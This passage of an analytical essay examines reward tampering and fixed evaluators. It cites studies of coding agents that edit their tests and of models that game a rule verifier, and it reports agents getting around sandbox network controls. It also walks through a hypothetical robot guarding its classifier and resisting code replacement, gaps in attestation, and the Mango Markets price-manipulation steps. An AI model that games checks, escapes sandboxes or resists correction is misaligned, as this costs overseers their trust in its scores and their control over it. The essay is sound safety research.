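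Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. They compare a reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original, $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. In the simple case they analyze, the agent's code can be only $c_0$ or a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the delusion box show a reward of 0. The agent can also fake the reward without losing any other information about the world.

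An optimal reward-seeker with its original code will set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. If something replaces its code with the simpleton, the reward drops to 0. So at each step

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0,$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the code that chose the agent's last action. The reward-seeker therefore gets exactly the same utility as the survival agent, and the two behave identically. This proof covers only optimal agents that already know their environment, under these special conditions. Ring and Orseau argue that the result has a more general meaning, because an agent that has already maximized its reward can improve its prospects only by making the reward last.

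Suppose the household robot has taped a photograph over its camera and now scores 1 per step. Each step brings a 1% chance that someone will replace its program with one that scores 0. Over the next 1,000 steps, its expected score is about 99 points, but it would get 1,000 if it could prevent the replacement. Even if the new program made the robot work without the photograph and score 0.6 per step, preventing the replacement would still gain it about 360 points.

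Other agents react to this threat differently. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to protect its code to keep acting intelligently, but survival alone would not be enough, because it still has to learn about the world.

An agent can have strong reasons both to protect its objective module and to feed it false inputs. A robot that gets high scores by showing photographs to its classifier would lose those scores if someone repaired the classifier, so it might guard the classifier's file more carefully than its owners would. An inspector who checked the file would find every weight unchanged.

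### Coding agents that change their graders

Many coding agents are scored by tests that check the programs they write. Training doesn't update these tests, so they are frozen in the weaker sense, but some agents have been able to change them.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which agents modified tests or scoring code without being asked. *Truthgate* (2026) describes the results of ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no legitimate solution can pass. The most advanced models often passed anyway, in some cases by changing the tests. The survey by Wang and colleagues treats tampering with tests, tools and observation channels as the last stage of an escalation that begins with simpler tricks, such as writing longer answers. Passing an impossible test shows that a grader the agent can tamper with isn't a reliable measure of its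 work, though it doesn't show that the model wants reward.

Houlamy and colleagues built a grading system that runs the agent's code in an environment it treats as compromised. A trusted component outside that environment holds the expected answers and assigns the score. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from two popular benchmarks to this system, and its scores matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of the agents' attempts.

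They then tested the converted tasks against 429 prepared attacks. The original graders accepted 230, and the new system accepted none. In a harder test, adversarial agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. The system rejected 75% of their attempts. None of the rest succeeded through a flaw in the system itself, and most exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. Protecting the grader thus stopped agents from tampering with it, but they could still pass the unaltered tests with bad solutions.

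A secure environment also doesn't remove an agent's inclination to look for shortcuts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 difficult programming tasks in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep programs from affecting anything outside it. The models could read files but not change them and had no network access, and Gui had removed the answers. Nearly every model still searched for an answer, mostly on the hardest tasks, but the sandbox remained secure. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where answers had leaked.

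### Better sandboxes or better incentives

LeCun considers failures of this kind an engineering problem. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around network controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for material related to their tasks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun considers such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do and their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He was talking about agents that escape, but his argument could also apply to altered graders.

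The two sandbox experiments partly support him, since careful isolation worked against current models. But Houlamy and colleagues explain that the OpenAI agents got out through a service they had permission to use, so a list of allowed destinations would not have stopped them. None of the grading systems they compared, including their own, fully prevents this kind of misuse.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They would rather design agents that have nothing to gain by tampering. Experiments with current models can't settle how well isolation will work on more capable ones, but LeCun's own explanation is a good reason not to rely on it alone. If the agents really were doing what people had asked, nothing in their task gave them a reason to stay inside the sandbox, and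 the sandbox was the only protection.

The cost module in LeCun's design would also be harder to isolate than a grader. A grader can run on another computer, with its answers hidden from the agent, and be used only after the agent has finished. The planner needs the cost module to score many possible plans before each action, and it uses the module's gradient to improve them. The robot could therefore learn a great deal about the module just by planning, even if it could never change the module's weights.

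### What write protection and attestation certify

Write protection prevents programs from changing part of a computer's storage. An operating system can do this by refusing permission, which works until the agent gains administrator rights. A read-only memory chip is safer because no program can write to it, although a robot with hands could still replace the chip. In either case, the protection guarantees only that the stored bits stay the same while it lasts.

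Hardware attestation lets someone else check what a computer has loaded. A security chip calculates a fingerprint of the module's code and weights,

$$h = H(\text{code}, \theta_R),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which in practice gives a different result if even one bit changes. The person checking sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with $h$, using a secret key that never leaves it. A valid signature with the expected fingerprint shows that a chip holding that key measured exactly the approved module. The random number prevents the agent from sending an old signature again.

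The chip usually takes this measurement when the module loads, so the module needs separate protection against later changes in memory. The table shows how these safeguards would perform if engineers applied them only to the joy classifier.

| What the robot does | Does write protection stop it? | Does attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the stored weights | Yes | Yes, when the computer next loads them |
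| Overwrites the classifier's output | No | No |
| Rewrites its planner to ignore the classifier | No | No |
| Builds a successor without the classifier | No | No |
| Tapes a photograph over its camera | No | No |

Engineers could also fingerprint the planner and the software that carries the score, which would reveal some attempts to bypass the classifier. But fingerprints work best for parts that never change. The robot's encoder, world model and critic keep learning, so their fingerprints would change with every update, and engineers couldn't tell from a new fingerprint whether training or tampering had caused the change. They could instead attest the training program and have the chip sign each update it produces. The signatures would show where the new weights came from, but not what the robot had learned.

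## When is a fixed evaluator enough?

Attestation can confirm that an evaluator hasn't changed, but that is useful only if the evaluator's input determines the correct answer. For example, whether a number is prime depends only on the number, so a correct program for testing primes never needs to change, no matter who submits the number or why.

More generally, suppose that the intended score depends only on the submitted object $o$:

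$$R^*(s) = f(o)$$

If a program can compute $f$, designers can freeze that program and it will be right about every input, including the strangest ones an optimizer finds. A harder search can then only turn up more objects that deserve their scores. (This still assumes that nobody can alter the program or its verdict.)

An input that is only evidence about something else offers no such guarantee. Two states that deserve different scores can produce the same input, as with the cheerful room and the empty one. Any function of $o$ then gives at least one of them the wrong score. Retraining the evaluator can't fix this unless its input also changes.

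### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Computer-checked proof is the best example of a fixed evaluator that works. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, divides the work between two programs. A large one, the elaborator, translates the author's proof into a minimal logical language, and a small one, the kernel, checks each step of the translation. For instance, a step may conclude B from "A" and "if A then B", but if it concludes C instead, the kernel rejects the proof.

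*Lecture 14*, notes from an MIT course (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter if the author of a proof is careless, dishonest or a machine, or if the elaborator has bugs, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Human referees can't always do this job. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of review, a panel of 12 referees was "99% sure" it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then organized a computer check, which took until 2014.

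The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a much larger case. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge acknowledges not fully understanding some of its methods.

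The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled every file and ran several checkers written independently of Lean's kernel. One, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached a limit on computation steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

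Using several checkers matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Con-leche and a related checker also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities ran their checks on an inert export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. A coding agent that rewrites its tests exploits the lack of this kind of separation.

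### What people still had to confirm

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the statement written in the file. It can't establish that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, which in ordinary notation is

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the author had accidentally restricted this to values of $s$ with real part above 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the software company noze, points out that no error message warns of a mistranslation like this.

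In this case, the statement came from someone other than the prover. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported its formalization well before anyone had a proof. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's files prove exactly that statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Sutherland also checked whether the result could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good test of whether the formal version expresses the hypothesis correctly.

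An extra assumption would have been just as damaging, because a Lean file can declare new axioms and the kernel accepts them without proof. If the files had declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, one more line would have "proved" it, and every step would have been valid. A Lean command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on, and here it listed only the three standard ones that Mathlib uses.

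People therefore had to read and agree on a one-line statement and the definitions it relies on, instead of 17 million lines that nobody could have read. This is much less work, but it is still work, and some people expect it to go wrong eventually. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet that within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated proof of an apparently significant result that turns out to be misstated or to exploit a flaw in Lean. The proof must first pass a standard comparison tool and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

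### A verifier that tested too little

Developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a reward model checks each answer. A fixed program can't be fooled by flattery or odd textures, but it can test the wrong property. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied a clear example in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026).

Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. A model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains and accepts it if every eastbound train satisfies it and no westbound train does.

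A model can pass this test without finding any pattern, by writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. GPT-5 mini did this openly in one task. In another, GPT-5 disguised its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, or another.

Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming the objects. They changed "train0" to "t1", for example, and renamed every car, but left colors and other attributes alone. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of names no longer matches anything. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original test and failed the renamed one.

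The table covers the hardest 250 of the 1,000 tasks. The last column is the sum of the real rules and the shortcuts, which is the score the original verifier would have given.

| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Original verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original test would have scored the weakest of the three GPT-5 models far above the strongest. Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, though it also found many more real rules at high effort.

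The models trained without verifiable rewards took no shortcuts. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open Olmo models trained with verifiable rewards also took none. The third, which was trained for longer, took 13.

The controlled experiment is much better evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model whose training differed only in the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together for about 250 steps and then diverged, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

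The designers could make this repair because the answer contained everything the verifier needed. A rule's text shows whether it refers to trains by name, so they could add the missing test and freeze the verifier again. The new version probably still has loopholes. A model could describe each eastbound train by a combination of features that no other train has, and renaming the trains wouldn't expose such a list. Testing the rule on new trains would catch most of these lists. Designers of a fixed verifier have to anticipate such loopholes, but they can at least look for them in the answers.

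### A contract that reads prices

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Often nobody can change a contract's code once it is in place. But a contract that lends money against collateral needs data on what the collateral is worth, and that data comes from outside the contract.

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. It had its own token, MNGO, which people also traded on other exchanges. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used those exchanges to obtain more than \$100 million from the platform. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the later steps:

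1. Eisenberg held one position on Mango Markets that gained value if MNGO rose and another that gained value if it fell.
2. Buying MNGO on the other exchanges drove up its price, so the first position appeared to be worth a great deal.
3. Eisenberg borrowed from Mango Markets with that position as collateral.
4. Minutes later, Eisenberg sold MNGO on the same exchanges. The price crashed, the second position gained value, and Eisenberg borrowed against that one too.

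A hypothetical example shows why this is profitable. Suppose a trader's position covers 100 million tokens bought at \$0.04 each. If the price rises to \$0.54, the position shows a profit of \$50 million. If pushing the price that high costs \$5 million and the contract will lend \$30 million against the profit, the trader can take the loan, abandon the collateral and come out \$25 million ahead.

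The contracts did what their code specified, and nobody had to alter them. The price accurately recorded recent MNGO trades, but it was terrible evidence of what a lender could get by selling the collateral.

A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports. The judge vacated the commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had not shown enough of a connection to New York to try him there.

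The wire fraud ruling is more relevant to fixed evaluators. The judge found that the evidence didn't show any false representation to Mango Markets. The law firm WeirFoulds attributes this to the contract being automated. The contract looked up a price without requiring the borrower to give any assurances about the collateral.

According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's own rules. The ruling therefore doesn't mean that whatever the code permits is legal. Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, arguing that the judge ignored critical evidence (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

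### Making a false price more expensive

A contract can use an average price over a period instead of the latest one. If the normal price is $p_0$ and an attacker holds it at $p_1$ for a time $\tau$ within an averaging window of length $T$, the contract sees

$$\bar p = p_0 + \frac{\tau}{T}\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

Suppose the attacker raises the price tenfold for five minutes. A one-hour average rises by only 75%. To raise that average tenfold in five minutes, the attacker would have to push the price to 109 times its normal level. Otherwise, they would have to hold it at ten times that level for the full hour, buying from everyone who wants to sell at that price.

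The drawback is that the contract also reacts slowly to real price changes. If a token falls from \$1 to \$0.40 and stays there, the one-hour average is still \$0.85 after 15 minutes. A contract that lends up to 80% of the average would then lend \$0.68 against collateral worth \$0.40, and anyone who noticed could take the difference without manipulating anything.

A contract can also take the median price from several exchanges. With five exchanges, an attacker has to move the price on three of them. But a small token may trade in only one or two places, and exchanges aren't fully independent. When the price rises on one, traders buy on the others to sell there, which pushes up the price on the others too. Each extra source also costs money and needs maintenance, and the contract needs a rule for what to do when some of them stop reporting. Eisenberg traded on more than one exchange, so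 a median would have made the attack more expensive but might not have prevented it.

Both methods make a false price reading more expensive to produce, but the price is still not a property of the collateral itself. The contract is safe only while producing a false reading costs more than an attacker can gain from it. A strict limit on loans against thinly traded tokens would also help, by reducing that gain.

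### Where human welfare fits

An objective such as "people are doing well" resembles the price feed much more than the proof. A proof's validity can be checked from the proof itself, but the household robot's joy classifier receives video, and a contented family and a drugged one can produce the same frames. The classifier also shares the train verifier's weakness, because the raters' five questions cover only part of what matters. Adding a sixth question would not make a recording of a happy evening better evidence of how people are doing.

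The robot's joy score is in some respects harder to protect than the lender's price. Faking a price costs money because the manipulator has to keep buying as other traders sell, while taping a photograph to a camera costs almost nothing. A price spike also tends to collapse soon after the buying stops, and traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, whereas nobody automatically profits from correcting a wrong joy score. Averaging the score over a month would defeat a brief deception, but the robot could leave the photograph up for the whole month. Averaging would also make the module slow to register that someone had been hurt.

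More sources would make deception harder, provided the robot can't influence them all. The designers have to know already which sources deserve trust, as the theorem on corrupted rewards implies.

Parts of the robot's objective do resemble the proof, however, because they apply to something submitted for checking, such as a motor command. A small frozen program could reject every command that exceeds a speed limit, regardless of how the planner arrived at it or how good the predicted result looked. Such a program could check only part of LeCun's rule against swinging an arm near people, since the command contains the speed of the swing but not whether people are nearby. A proof checker could confirm that a plan keeps the arm away from every person in the robot's world model, but not that the model includes everyone actually present, such as a child who has just walked in behind the robot.
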